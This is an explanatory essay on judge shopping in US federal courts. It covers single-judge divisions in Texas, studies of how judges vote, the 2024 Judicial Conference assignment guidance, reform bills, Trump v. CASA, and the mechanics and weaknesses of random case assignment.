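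Other plaintiffs have sued in Amarillo with even weaker ties to it. In the autumn of 2024 Trump, then a candidate living in Florida, sued the New York broadcaster CBS there over an interview. He justified filing in Amarillo on the ground that some people in the town had watched the interview. By February 2025 CBS had signalled that it would offer a large settlement, and the Brennan Center suggested that predictions about Kacsmaryk may have played a part. This is uncertain because CBS's parent company also needed the new administration to approve a merger.

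### Vladeck's count

The best-known figures on this practice come from Stephen Vladeck, then a law professor at the University of Texas. In September 2022 he filed a brief as an outside expert in Texas and Louisiana's Supreme Court case over immigration enforcement. He had looked at 28 suits by Texas against the Biden administration. Texas filed 20 of them in federal trial courts in Texas, and 19 of those went to judges appointed by Republican presidents, according to *UT Law Prof Calls Out Texas' 'Deliberate Strategy of Judge Shopping'* (Casady, 2022).

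A fair lottery would also have sent most of the cases to Republican appointees, because Republican presidents appointed most of the federal judges in Texas. If three-quarters of the judges in the draw were Republican appointees, they would get 19 or more of 20 cases about 2% of the time, rising to about 39% if the share were nine-tenths.

A count by party also can't show whether a state sued where judges tended to be friendly or picked out individual judges. The government lawyer's count in the Victoria case is better evidence of picking individual judges. It also covered 28 suits, though evidently not the same 28, and in 18 of them Texas had known for certain which judge it would get.

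### How far judges differ

Choosing a judge would matter little if all judges ruled alike. In *Are Trump Judges Different?*, Klerman (2025), one of the two scholars who named forum selling, tested whether they do in challenges to the immigration policies of Trump's second term. (The paper is dated January 2025, which must be a slip for 2026 because it covers rulings up to August 2025.) A law student working under Klerman classified each judge's vote to grant, refuse, uphold or lift an order against the government. The table shows his results for trial and appeals courts alongside those of earlier studies he reviews.

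| Votes | Trump appointees | Other Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the government on immigration policy | 58% | 29% | 21% |
| For gun rights | about 40% | 28% | not given |
| For religious-freedom claims | 77% | 44% | 7% |
| For religious claims by Christians and Jews, appeals courts only | 54% | in between | 31% |
| For religious claims by Muslims, appeals courts only | 17% | in between | 44% |

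The gun figures are from Brown, Epstein and Gulati, the first religion row is from Rothschild, and the last two rows are from Choi, Gulati and Posner. By contrast, Kennedy and Su compared sentences for the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and found no sign that Trump appointees sentenced differently.

Klerman's samples are small. The 58% is 11 votes out of 19, and the 29% is 6 out of 21. A gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two groups had the same voting tendencies. The judges also did not all hear the same cases, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

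Klerman then divided the Trump appointees by age. Those aged 55 or under voted for the government 8 times out of 10 (80%), and the older ones 3 times out of 9 (33%). He thinks the most likely explanation is that younger judges hope Trump will promote them. He puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at 4%, but an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives about 7%. The gun study found a similar split by age, but the appeals-court study of religion found none.

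Ho has a similar theory about judges, with the politics reversed. He compares them to sports referees, who tend to favour the home team because they dislike being booed, and he worries that judges will give in to elite criticism. If either theory is right, a judge's rulings depend partly on whose approval the judge wants, and a plaintiff who can choose the judge can exploit that.

Group averages are also a poor guide to any one judge. O'Connor belongs with the "other Republican appointees", whose immigration votes looked much like those of Democratic appointees, but plaintiffs who file in Wichita Falls don't expect him to rule like a typical member of that group.

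### The federal government comes to Texas

After Trump returned to office, federal lawyers began using the same courts. *Trump's DOJ Lost in Five Cities* (Fanone, 2026), an opinion piece drawing on a *New York Times* investigation, describes the Justice Department's attempts to obtain medical records of minors who had received transgender care. Judges in Boston, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Seattle rejected or sharply limited its demands. The department then went to court in Fort Worth for a Rhode Island hospital's records, arguing that it ran its nationwide investigation from northern Texas. O'Connor granted the request.

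Mary McElroy, a federal judge in Rhode Island, called this "dirty pool" and told a government lawyer, "You chose Judge O'Connor in Texas. Let's just admit that." But according to the court's published figures, an ordinary civil case filed in Fort Worth had only a 45% chance of being assigned to him. The department could have guaranteed that assignment by filing in Wichita Falls. It had clearly picked a favourable courthouse after a string of defeats, which is reason enough for complaint, but it may have been assigned O'Connor by chance.

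Chance played no part in assigning a judge to *Texas v. DOJ*, which the state filed in Wichita Falls on 22 June 2026. Texas wanted to get rid of a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases indefinitely, and the Justice Department, nominally the defendant, agreed. According to Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours*, Texas filed its complaint at 1:51 p.m. and the two sides jointly asked for judgment at 2:59. O'Connor ruled at 6:29, annulling the rule and barring future administrations from issuing a similar one without express authority from Congress.

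Nobody argued the other side, and nobody could appeal because neither party had lost. The law professor Monica Haymond told Talking Points Memo that friendly settlements between the government and its challengers go back decades, but she thought this ruling differed in its speed and breadth. A randomly assigned judge might have asked harder questions, but the case would still have had nobody arguing the other side.

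The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally polices monopolies and deceptive marketing, was criticised for a suit filed the same month. ABC News' *Federal Trade Commission sues leading transgender health group* (2026) reported that the agency and four states had sued the World Professional Association for Transgender Health. Techdirt's *FTC Sues Transgender Health Nonprofit* (2026) reported that a federal court had found, a month before the suit, that the agency's investigation violated the First Amendment.

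The case went to O'Connor, and the FTC asked him for an emergency order limiting the association's ability to seek help from another court. The Advocate's *Trump officials were so extreme in transgender health case* (2026) reports that he instead cancelled the hearing and said he would wait for James Boasberg, the chief trial judge in Washington, to rule first in the association's own suit there. In October, Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* was still reporting concern about the choice of court.

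### The argument over one chosen judge

Critics say that a single trial judge, picked by the plaintiff, should not set policy for the whole country. Ho replies that if nationwide orders are the problem, courts should stop issuing them, in big cities as well as small towns. In 2025, the Supreme Court sharply limited nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA*, but it left open whether a judge can set aside an agency's rule for everyone. Plaintiffs would gain less from choosing a judge if orders were narrower, but they could still choose one, and an order covering only Texas would still affect some 30 million people.

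Ho also thinks the Judicial Conference targeted the wrong courts, because higher courts review constitutional rulings afresh, whereas a bankruptcy judge's approval of lawyers' fees is hard to overturn. Delaware took 45 of the 79 big bankruptcies filed in 2000, and professional fees in those 45 came to more than $1 billion. Ho has a point about priorities, but appeals take time, and the Brennan Center argues that plaintiffs gain from delaying a national policy for months even if they eventually lose. Trial judges also decide which evidence to believe or exclude, and appeals courts have to work with those decisions.

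Another argument against a district-wide draw is distance. Ho says someone in Amarillo would probably end up before a judge 400 miles away in Dallas. That would be a real burden for a Panhandle rancher with a grievance against a federal agency, but the argument is weaker for the state of Idaho or an organisation from Tennessee. The district doesn't always provide a local judge anyway. Hendrix takes all the new cases in Abilene and San Angelo, but his chambers are in Lubbock, more than 100 miles from either.

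Ho thinks the real wrong is forum selling. By his count, appeals courts have overruled one single-judge division in Texas at least 28 times for refusing to transfer patent cases, but have never done so to the Amarillo division. The comparison shows less than he suggests, because appeals courts almost never grant this kind of relief outside patent cases. Still, the Brennan Center doesn't accuse Kacsmaryk of advertising for cases the way Albright did, and plaintiffs can shop for a judge who has done nothing to invite them.

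Much of Ho's speech is about hypocrisy, and some of his examples are good. In Austin, three senior judges receive cases only with their consent, which critics don't mention. The Justice Department under Biden sued Texas over a floating barrier in the Rio Grande. That stretch of the river belongs to the Del Rio Division, which has its own federal court, but the department filed in Austin, more than 200 miles away. The University of Texas named a law centre after Judge Justice. O'Connor made a similar argument later in 2024 in a speech to the Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group. According to Fanone, he portrayed the district's critics as trying to undermine the judiciary.

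The charge of selective criticism now applies to the other side too. The *New York Times* reporter Mattathias Schwartz told KERA News that the Trump administration complains about "rogue" judges when it loses, then gets individual judges in northern Texas to do much the same thing in its favour. Hypocrisy among the critics wouldn't make judge shopping a good practice. If liberals shopped for judges in Tyler and conservatives do so in Amarillo, a rule that stopped both would address Ho's complaint.

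Vladeck's brief predates Ho's speech but contains a reply to the claim that everybody shops. He called Texas's behaviour worse than forum shopping and "a deliberate strategy of judge shopping". Ho's examples include the Justice Department's suit against Apple, which the department probably filed in New Jersey to get an appeals court open to cracking down on monopolies. By Vladeck's distinction, that is ordinary forum shopping, because choosing a region determines which case law applies but doesn't by itself guarantee a particular trial judge.

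### A friendly pool and a friendly judge

The hardest of Ho's examples for critics to answer are San Francisco and Greenbelt, Maryland, where Democratic attorneys general like to file. Each has several judges, but all were appointed by presidents of one party, so filing there may not be very different from filing in Amarillo.

As a rough illustration based on Klerman's averages, suppose that a challenger to Trump's immigration policy wins before 79% of Democratic appointees, 71% of older-style Republican appointees and 42% of Trump appointees. In a court where half the judges are Democratic appointees and the rest divide equally between the other two groups, the challenger's chance is about 68%. Moving to an all-Democratic courthouse raises it by 11 points, to 79%. Now suppose that the Democratic appointees themselves vary, from 60% for the most cautious to 95% for the boldest. A plaintiff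 who can choose the judge gets the 95% chance, while one who can only choose the courthouse still averages 79% and sometimes draws the most cautious judge.

The gap between the two practices therefore depends on how much the judges in the pool differ. If all the judges in Greenbelt ruled alike, a random draw there would protect the defendant no better than a single-judge division. Likewise, drawing an AI debate's judge at random from copies of one model has the same effect as always assigning the same judge.

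The court in Washington, D.C., draws from a more varied pool of 22 judges, appointed by presidents of both parties. Helmers and Love found that most of the early suits against the second Trump administration were filed there. They saw no compelling evidence of judge shopping, according to the Leavey School of Business' *Leavey Professor Christian Helmers Teams with Santa Clara Law Professor Brian Love*. When the Associated Press sued over its exclusion from White House events, the case went to Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, who ruled in the agency's favour in April 2025.

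The Brennan Center says liberals judge-shop less partly because they have fewer opportunities. That may be true, but Helmers and Love identified almost a dozen single-judge divisions with a relatively liberal judge, so liberal plaintiffs did have some opportunities.

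## The 2024 Judicial Conference policy and its effect

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference advised the district courts to draw judges for policy lawsuits from the whole district. The Northern District of Texas, whose single-judge divisions had caused much of the controversy, declined to follow the advice.

### From patent suits to policy suits

The policy grew out of the complaint about Waco that Senators Tillis and Leahy sent to Chief Justice Roberts in November 2021. Roberts, who presides over the Conference, called for a study of how courts assign patent cases. The Conference had already supported random assignment since 1995, as U.S. Courts noted.

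The Conference's Committee on Court Administration and Case Management found during the study that bankruptcies and other civil suits might have the same problem. Meanwhile, the mifepristone case and others like it made single-judge divisions a national controversy. In its patent report, which reached Congress in October 2023, the committee concluded that district courts already had the most effective remedy because they write their own assignment rules, so it offered them guidance.

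### A broad announcement and a narrower policy

According to the announcement of 12 March 2024, the policy covered all civil suits seeking to bar or mandate state or federal action, and courts would assign judges to those suits at random from across the district. Many people took this as an order to the courts. For example, the Anchorage Daily News article *Conservative judges and Republican lawmakers slam new policy that limits judge shopping* (2024) describes a policy that "requires" random assignment.

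Three days later the committee's chair, Judge Gregory Van Tatenhove, sent the courts the policy's text. Under *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024), district courts "should" use district-wide assignment when a suit seeks to bar or mandate the statewide enforcement of a state law or the nationwide enforcement of a federal one. "Law" here includes an agency's rules, policies and orders.

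Suppose a rancher sues to stop a federal agency from applying a wetlands rule to one ranch. The announcement would cover the suit because it seeks to bar federal action, but the policy itself would not, because the agency could still enforce the rule against everyone else.

*The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment “Policy”* (Anderson and Gugliuzza, 2024) describes confusion in the few days between the two documents. It calls the aim commendable but argues that what the Conference did had at least three major flaws.

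The Conference probably settled the policy's wording before the first Republican letter and summarised it badly in its announcement. That letter, dated the day before Van Tatenhove's memo, already quotes the phrase "apply district-wide assignment", which is in the policy but not in the announcement. Some Republican senators wrote that "cooler heads have prevailed", but the letter's date suggests that the Conference had not backed down under political pressure.

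### What the guidance covers

The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) combines the policy on statewide and nationwide suits with general advice for all civil cases, including patent cases. Under the general advice, courts should avoid any practice that makes it likely that a particular judge will get a case, unless they decide that the case belongs in a particular place. They can draw judges from the whole district for all cases or certain types, or have the judge in a single-judge division share its cases with judges elsewhere.

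The inquiry began with patents, but its firmest recommendation, the specific policy, covers suits that seek to stop the government from enforcing a law. It doesn't cover an ordinary patent suit, in which one company seeks money from another. The general advice does discourage arrangements like Judge Gilstrap's 90% share in Marshall.

The guidance doesn't cover criminal cases at all, and the committee left bankruptcy for further study.

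The general advice also doesn't specify how large a share of a division's cases one judge may receive. A court could assign two-thirds of the cases to one judge and the rest to another and say that it had adopted shared assignment, even though plaintiffs would still know which judge they would probably get.

### The steps against evasion

A court that wants to assign some suits by a special draw needs a way to identify them, and plaintiffs have a motive to disguise them. The guidance suggests several safeguards.

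Under the 2024 policy, courts should put their assignment practices in published rules or orders and post any internal plans on their websites, with the stated purpose of public confidence. Publication also makes it harder for a court to depart from its own rules unnoticed, and it removes the advantage of local lawyers who know an unwritten practice. But it also lets every plaintiff see where the single-judge divisions are, so it helps against judge shopping only if the published rules assign judges at random.

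The standard cover sheet for a new case should note any request for statewide or nationwide relief. Otherwise, a clerk might miss the request and put the case in the local draw.

A plaintiff could also file a modest suit, get the local judge and then ask for a nationwide order. Under the guidance, a party who asks for such an order later should have to state the request prominently in the motion's caption, the heading on its first page.

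The last safeguard covers plaintiffs who add such a request after opening the case. If they do so by amending the complaint or filing a motion within, for example, thirty days, or before anything significant has happened in the case, the judge should send the case back to the clerk for a district-wide draw. To keep the original judge, a plaintiff would have to wait until the thirty days were over and the case was well under way. Someone who needs an emergency order can't easily wait that long, but a state challenging a long-standing rule might be able to.

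Sending cases back to the district-wide draw gives plaintiffs a second chance at a preferred judge. Judge O'Connor, for example, is assigned 45% of civil cases in Fort Worth. If a district-wide draw gave each of twelve judges an equal chance, a Fort Worth plaintiff who asked for nationwide relief at the start would have about an 8% chance of getting him. A plaintiff who started with a narrow suit would have a 45% chance. If another judge got the case, the plaintiff could add the nationwide request and enter the district-wide draw, bringing the total chance to almost 50%.

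A court could prevent this by using the district-wide draw for every challenge to a government policy, even when the plaintiff first asks for narrow relief. The announcement had described something close to this. AI debates would have the same weakness if a debater could learn the judge's name and then trigger a new draw by changing the question.

### Why the policy did not bind anyone

Federal law leaves the division of cases to each court, and the Conference can't override that law. Van Tatenhove wrote that the policies "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion". The guidance also cites a law that lets a regional council of judges make any orders needed for the effective administration of justice. A council might have used that power to make a reluctant district follow the policies, but the guidance doesn't suggest this.

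Republican senators McConnell, Cornyn and Tillis wrote to about a dozen chief judges. Tillis signed even though his own complaint had started the process. In their U.S. Senate letter of 14 March 2024 to David Godbey, then chief judge in northern Texas, they argued that the law did not already require random assignment, because if it did, nobody would have needed the bill to require it that failed in 1999.

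A week later McConnell, Cornyn and 17 other Republican senators wrote to the director of the courts' administrative office. In the letter, which Cornyn's office published in *Cornyn, GOP Colleagues to Judicial Conference* (2024), they complained that the Conference was taking over Congress's job, that the policy was lopsided, and that it wouldn't stop nationwide injunctions.

The senators were right that the policy was only a recommendation, but their constitutional argument is weaker. They wrote that district-wide assignment would change the effect of the venue laws. Those laws determine where a plaintiff may sue, and choosing a judge at random from the whole district doesn't change that. Congress created the divisions, but in 1988 it stopped requiring plaintiffs to sue in the proper one.

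The complaint that the policy is lopsided is stronger. A district-wide draw does not prevent judge shopping where every judge in the district leans the same way, so conservatives could no longer count on a favorable judge by filing in Amarillo, while liberals could still do so in districts where all the judges lean their way. This is a good argument for drawing judges from more than one district, but the senators used it to argue for leaving Amarillo as it was.

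They were also right that judges could still issue nationwide orders under the policy, which would affect only who could issue them. But the choice of judge matters even for narrow orders, as the patent suits in Waco showed.

### Northern Texas says no

Godbey had already explained his court's reluctance in May 2023, after Schumer's first letter. The district covers more than 96,000 square miles, and he thought that assigning judges at random in all civil cases would cause trouble for jurors, witnesses and court staff. He added that the random assignment of "a small slice of civil cases" might be different.

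Schumer took up that phrase in a second letter, which Senate Democrats (2024) published on 21 March. He argued that the new policy covered exactly such a slice, and that judges might not need to travel at all because a suit over national policy has no strong tie to any one courthouse. The similarly large Western District next door, he added, had kept working after it began assigning Waco's patent cases to judges at random. He also asked how many statewide or nationwide suits the court had received in 2023, which would have settled much of the argument about logistics.

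The district's judges met on 27 March. KERA's *North Texas federal court won't adopt guidelines to curb judge shopping* reports that Godbey told Schumer two days later that they would not change their case assignment process "at this time". He had described this as the consensus, but Talking Points Memo's *McConnell’s New Bill Reveals Unrelenting Pressure To Curb Judge-Shopping* reports that one of the judges told the *New York Times* there was no such consensus.

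The objection about distance was reasonable for all civil cases, but it doesn't explain why the court rejected the narrower version. The court also ended the random draw in Lubbock at the end of 2024.

The committee that drafts the rules for civil cases then considered a binding national rule. At its October 2024 meeting, some members doubted that the judiciary had the authority to impose one. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, threatened to vote against a bill creating more judgeships unless the judiciary dropped the idea. By November, the courts' administrative office had told Roy and another person familiar with the matter that the rule would not go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Drops Push to Curb Judge Shopping After GOP Backlash* (2024). The office declined to comment.

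### Districts that changed their rules

Massachusetts is the clearest example of a district that acted on the policy. Its order of 11 February 2025 applies to civil suits seeking to bar or mandate nationwide enforcement of a federal law. Springfield and Worcester each had a single district judge, appointed by Obama and Biden respectively, so the order removed an opportunity for liberal plaintiffs to choose their judge. CBS News' *The courts where nationwide injunctions are originating* noted that the order came only weeks after a challenge in the state to President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship.

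CBS News also reported in 2025 that almost every federal district followed the guidance, and Vladeck told the network that northern Texas was really the only holdout. CBS News didn't list the districts, and those that followed the guidance didn't necessarily change because of it. A district that already drew its judges from a common pool had nothing to change. A district can also follow the policy on nationwide suits and still send every other case in a division to one judge.

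Even if Vladeck is right, one district that doesn't follow the policy can be enough for judge shopping to continue. Texas can sue anywhere in Texas, and other states can join its suits, as 25 did in *Utah v. Walsh*. Ending judge shopping in Springfield and Worcester doesn't affect a plaintiff who wanted to file in Amarillo.

### Four bills in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by changing the law on case assignment, and members of both parties have proposed bills to do so. Demand Justice, a progressive court advocacy group, argues that Congress has to act because the courts are unlikely to act uniformly. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Deborah Ross, both Democrats, proposed the first of the four main bills, the Fair Courts Act, in 2023. Schumer's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2024) would have written the Conference's policy into law. McConnell responded with the *Stop Helping Outcome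 Preferences Act*, or SHOP Act. In July 2026, Senator Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *BOASBERG Act* (2026), whose name refers to Judge Boasberg in Washington.

| Bill | Main mechanism | Effect on Amarillo | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Courts Act | No judge has more than a 25% chance of getting a case; three judges decide on nationwide relief | At least four judges would share its cases | Sent to committee in May 2023; lapsed in January 2025 |
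| End Judge Shopping Act | District-wide draw for suits seeking statewide or nationwide relief | Those suits would leave the single-judge division | Introduced in April 2024; lapsed in January 2025 |
| SHOP Act | Limits on how far an injunction can reach | Kacsmaryk would keep his cases but could do less with them | Sent to committee in April 2024; lapsed in January 2025 |
| BOASBERG Act | Random assignment of all civil cases; limits on chief judges | Probably none at the filing stage | Introduced on 28 July 2026; not law |

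Schumer's bill is slightly broader than the Conference's policy. The policy covers suits seeking declaratory judgments and injunctions, while the bill also covers suits asking a court to "vacate" or "set aside" a law or rule. Litigants might otherwise argue that annulling a regulation is not an injunction. The bill requires courts to assign these cases randomly to one of the district's judges, but it doesn't require that each judge have an equal chance, so a draw that gave one judge 90% of the cases would arguably comply. Fox News' *How judge shopping shaping legal fights against President Trump's agenda* reported in March 2025 that the proposal had made little progress.

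The Fair Courts Act addresses unequal draws directly with a 25% limit on a judge's share of cases. The limit, summarised in The Lobby News' *Fair Courts Act of 2023* (2023), applies to cases generally, not only to challenges to government policy. It would have ruled out both Amarillo's arrangement and O'Connor's 45% share in Fort Worth. Representative Ross's office says in *Democrats unveil another bill taking aim at judge shopping tactics* that the bill makes allowances for districts with too few judges to meet the limit.

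The bill would also require a panel of three randomly chosen judges, including at least one from an appeals court, to hear requests for nationwide relief. The losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court. Wyden and Ross (2023), in *Fair Courts Act*, point out that courts used such panels for constitutional challenges to state and federal laws until 1976 and still use them for disputes over electoral districts.

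A panel helps most when the judge a plaintiff wants is unusual. Suppose a share f of the judges in a large pool would grant an order and the rest would refuse it. One random judge grants it with probability f. If the judges vote independently, at least two of three grant it with probability

3f² − 2f³.

If a quarter of a district's judges would grant the order, replacing a single judge with a three-judge panel lowers the plaintiff's chance from 25% to about 16%. If three-quarters would grant it, the chance rises from 75% to about 84%. Panels therefore reduce the influence of an outlying judge, but they help plaintiffs who file in a district where most judges favor them. Wyden accepted that plaintiffs might still shop for a region, and saw the panel as a check on individual judges.

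McConnell's bill would limit injunctions to the parties and people in a similar position within the district, but it would not change how courts assign policy suits. In *McConnell on SHOP Act* (2024), the senator argued that the problem was that any single judge could issue national injunctions, not one judge in northern Texas. The bill would also change where companies can file for bankruptcy and where patent owners can sue, and it would punish lawyers for certain kinds of judge shopping.

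In *SHOP Act Delivers Real Solutions To Judge Shopping* (2024), McConnell defined judge shopping as improperly steering a case to a judge or trying to get rid of an unwelcome one after assignment. By that definition, a plaintiff who files in Amarillo is not judge shopping, because the court's own rules send the case to Kacsmaryk. The definition doesn't address the objection of Amarillo's critics, who want the assignment rules themselves changed.

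Schmitt's BOASBERG Act looks like the strictest of the four at first. Every district court would have to assign all civil cases at random, under a rule ensuring that no party, lawyer or judge can influence which judge gets a case. Chief judges could not assign cases to themselves outside the draw, and judges could not decline the cases they drew. A chief judge could move a case for efficiency only with the public consent of most of the district's active judges. The court would have to explain publicly why it reassigned a case or could not assign one at random, and publish yearly statistics on reassignments. Lawyers who tried to manipulate the draw could face discipline or have their case dismissed.

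The bill would also require courts to publish their assignment rules but keep secret which judge is on call for emergencies, because a plaintiff who knew the schedule could wait to file until a preferred judge was on call.

A clause near the end of the section on district courts undoes much of this by providing that nothing in that section prevents a court from assigning a division's cases "to 1 or more judges". Amarillo could presumably keep assigning its cases to a single judge. Opponents of that practice could point to the rule against letting a party select the judge, but the clause about divisions is more specific and would probably prevail. The court observers Law360 consulted for *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* didn't expect the bill to make much difference.

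The bill would also randomly reassign a case to another judge once the Supreme Court had reversed the first judge or put one of that judge's orders on hold. Schmitt had Boasberg in mind, whom he calls "the poster child for a rogue judge" in his office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026). But the same rule would have taken the mifepristone case away from Kacsmaryk in April 2023, when the justices suspended his order. By then the plaintiffs had already received their first ruling from the judge they chose.

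A 2025 House bill, also named the End Judge Shopping Act, would bar single-judge divisions from issuing nationwide injunctions. Congress Docket's *End Judge Shopping Act* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to a committee that April.

### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

In June 2025, the Supreme Court did part of what McConnell wanted. Three trial judges had blocked Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given the federal courts. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued but may not extend it to everyone else simply because the policy looks unlawful. The justices did not decide whether Trump's order was constitutional.

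Justice Elena Kagan dissented, although she had complained in 2022 about plaintiffs seeking out a single judge to halt a national policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rampant court shopping against Trump gets reprieve with Supreme Court decision*.

*CASA* makes a friendly judge less valuable, but it leaves several ways to get a broad order. Plaintiffs can bring a class action on behalf of everyone affected, and a state can argue that only a broad order would fully protect it. Plaintiffs can still ask a judge to set aside a federal regulation for everyone. A year after *CASA*, O'Connor set aside the rule on shelving deportation cases in this way.

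The decision also exposes a gap in the Conference's policy, which applies only when a plaintiff seeks statewide relief from a state law or nationwide relief from a federal one. If Texas responds to *CASA* by asking a judge to block a federal rule only in Texas, the policy would no longer cover its suit, even though the order would apply to a whole state. A district that had adopted the policy word for word could then send the case to a single-judge division. Narrower orders and random assignment each make sense as remedies, but in this case seeking a narrower order would exempt the suit from the policy's random assignment.

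### Whether plaintiffs still shop

Daniel Klerman and Alex Klerman measured forum and judge shopping in challenges to Biden's and Trump's immigration policies. They found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for favourable courts, but only conservatives shop for individual judges. They concluded that neither the 2024 policy nor *CASA* has curbed either practice so far, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026).

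CBS News found a similar pattern in suits seeking nationwide relief. Victoria and Amarillo were the first and third most common places to challenge the Biden administration. Of more than 300 suits against the second Trump administration, Massachusetts had the most outside Washington, with 34, followed by Maryland, California and New York. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because the Biden figures cover cases the government appealed, which overrepresents courts where it had lost, while the Trump figures cover all the suits CBS News was tracking.

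The Klermans call the evidence on the two reforms limited, and one reason is timing. Biden left office ten months after the Conference adopted its policy. Since then, most challenges to federal immigration policy have come from liberals, who the Klermans found weren't choosing individual judges anyway. There was therefore less than a year to observe how conservative challengers responded. *CASA* is even more recent, and immigration cases may not be typical of other policy suits.

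A policy can also fail in two ways. Plaintiffs may find a way around a random draw, or the court they prefer may never introduce one. Northern Texas never introduced one, so judge shopping there is little evidence of whether district-wide assignment works. In Waco, where the court did impose a draw, new patent filings fell sharply. This suggests that voluntary adoption failed where it mattered most, and that random draws have hardly been tested in policy suits.

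The Klermans recommend assigning litigation of national importance at random among judges nationwide. With more than 600 federal trial judgeships, plaintiffs could not count on getting a particular judge, or on getting a friendly pool of judges by filing in Amarillo or Greenbelt. Fox News reported on a similar idea in 2025, a lottery for three-judge panels from around the country.

A national draw would need a definition of national importance that plaintiffs couldn't avoid by drafting their complaints differently. *CASA* now lets them avoid the Conference's policy that way. The draw would also need a rule for which court hears appeals. If a case from Texas went to a judge in Oregon, and the appeals court for Oregon reviewed the ruling, the draw would determine the governing case law as well as the judge. If the appeals court for Texas reviewed it instead, plaintiffs would still have a reason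 to file in Texas.

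## How a random draw works and how it has been steered

A court that assigns cases at random still has to decide which judges are in the draw, how often each should be picked, and what happens when a judge can't take a case. Lawyers have found ways around most of those decisions, and the people who run the draw can also steer assignments.

### From the filing to the judge

The Southern District of New York, the federal trial court for Manhattan and some of the counties north of it, describes its procedure in unusual detail. Under its *Rules for the Division of Business Among District Judges* (2026), the clerk assigns each new civil case by lot to one judge, who normally keeps it to the end. The full-time judges get roughly equal shares over time. The chief judge takes only as many cases as administrative duties allow, and senior judges, who are partly retired, tell a committee how many new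 cases they want and what kinds.

The clerk draws separately within each category of case, which keeps one judge from getting a run of the most demanding ones. In criminal cases, a magistrate judge, a more junior judicial officer, pulls a name from the wheel in open court. If the indictment is sealed, nobody draws a judge until the court unseals it.

There are exceptions to the draw. Judges can transfer cases to each other by consent, and a duty judge handles emergencies when the assigned judge is away. The judges choose their weeks on duty in order of seniority. If one duty judge turns down a request, the party can't take it to the next one unless the circumstances have changed. But a party can still wait for a preferred judge's week, which is why the BOASBERG Act would keep the duty schedule secret.

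A judge's odds can also change during the year without anyone changing a rule. In June 2023 Judge Aileen Cannon in southern Florida received the criminal case over the classified documents Donald Trump had kept after leaving office. She had already ruled for Trump in a dispute about the same documents, and an appeals court had reversed her. Macfarlane reports that the clerk said Cannon's chance was higher than usual by June because some senior judges had probably filled their quotas for the year. If three of twelve equally weighted judges drop out, the chance for each of the others rises from 8% to 11%. A lawyer who tracked the quotas could file when a preferred judge's odds were higher.

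Macfarlane points out that the quotas can't explain why Cannon also got a January 2023 suit in which a man tried to have Trump declared ineligible for office. That suit made the documents prosecution her third Trump case in less than a year. Judging whether three is a lot requires counting the Trump cases she didn't get as well. Trump filed his 2022 suit against Hillary Clinton in Fort Pierce, where Cannon was the only judge, but the case went to an appointee of Bill Clinton.

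### Dealing from a deck

Before courts had software, some assigned cases to judges with a deck of cards. Judge Curtis Collier describes the method in the Eastern District of Tennessee's *Random Assignment of Federal Judges Is Important to Retain Public Confidence* (2025). The deck held several cards for each judge, and the clerk turned over the top card for each new case. The same name could come up several times in a row.

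A deck is less random than it looks, because each card dealt changes the odds for the rest. Suppose it holds four cards for each of five judges. Case assignments are public, so after eighteen cases anyone who has kept count knows which two cards remain. If both are for the same judge, that judge is certain to get the next case. If four cards remain and three are for one judge, that judge has a 75% chance of getting it. A plaintiff in no hurry can wait to file until the odds favour the judge they want.

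Courts had good reason to put up with this, because a deck gives every judge exactly the same number of cases by the time it runs out. If the clerk instead drew from all five names each time, the judges would average 20 of every 100 cases, but one would commonly get 15 and another 25. Reshuffling at an unannounced point well before the deck runs out keeps the workloads fairly even and makes counting much less useful. Software that raises the odds for whichever judge has fallen behind has the same weakness as the deck.

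### Two judges in Houston

In 2016 the bankruptcy court in Houston began sending large, complex cases to a panel of two judges, David Jones and Marvin Isgur. The court chose between them at random, but the draw didn't matter to a company that was happy with either judge, and a company that wanted only Jones had an even chance of getting him. Large companies can often choose among several bankruptcy courts, and Houston soon became one of the busiest in the country for such cases.

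A small panel has advantages, because big bankruptcies move fast and lawyers and lenders value judges who have handled dozens of them and whose habits they know. But a company that knows both possible judges well enough to predict how its case will go is in nearly the same position as one that has picked its judge.

Jones resigned in October 2023, after it emerged that he had been living with a bankruptcy lawyer whose firm regularly appeared in his court. An even draw between two judges sends half of the large cases to each. With twelve judges in the draw, the conflict would have affected far fewer cases.

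The following March, the LSTA (2024), a trade association for the corporate loan market, reported that it had joined other groups in proposing random assignment for all complex bankruptcies. Lenders have an interest in this because the company that owes them money usually chooses the court.

The number of judges in a draw can also mislead when their shares of cases are unequal. A better measure is the chance that two cases in a row go to the same judge, which is the sum of the squared shares. That chance is 50% for two judges with equal shares and about 8% for twelve. Fort Worth's three judges have shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, which gives 41.5%, about midway between Houston's two-judge panel (50%) and an even three-way draw (33%).

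### Filing copies

Even a large, fair draw loses much of its force if a party can enter it more than once. Let p be the chance that one draw produces the judge a plaintiff wants. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p, and m independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^m, so the chance of getting the judge at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

After Waco began assigning patent cases at random, Judge Albright received about 11% of each month's new unrelated cases. At that rate, five draws give about a 44% chance of getting him at least once.

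| Chance in one draw | Two draws | Five draws | Ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 11% | 21% | 44% | 69% |
| 25% | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

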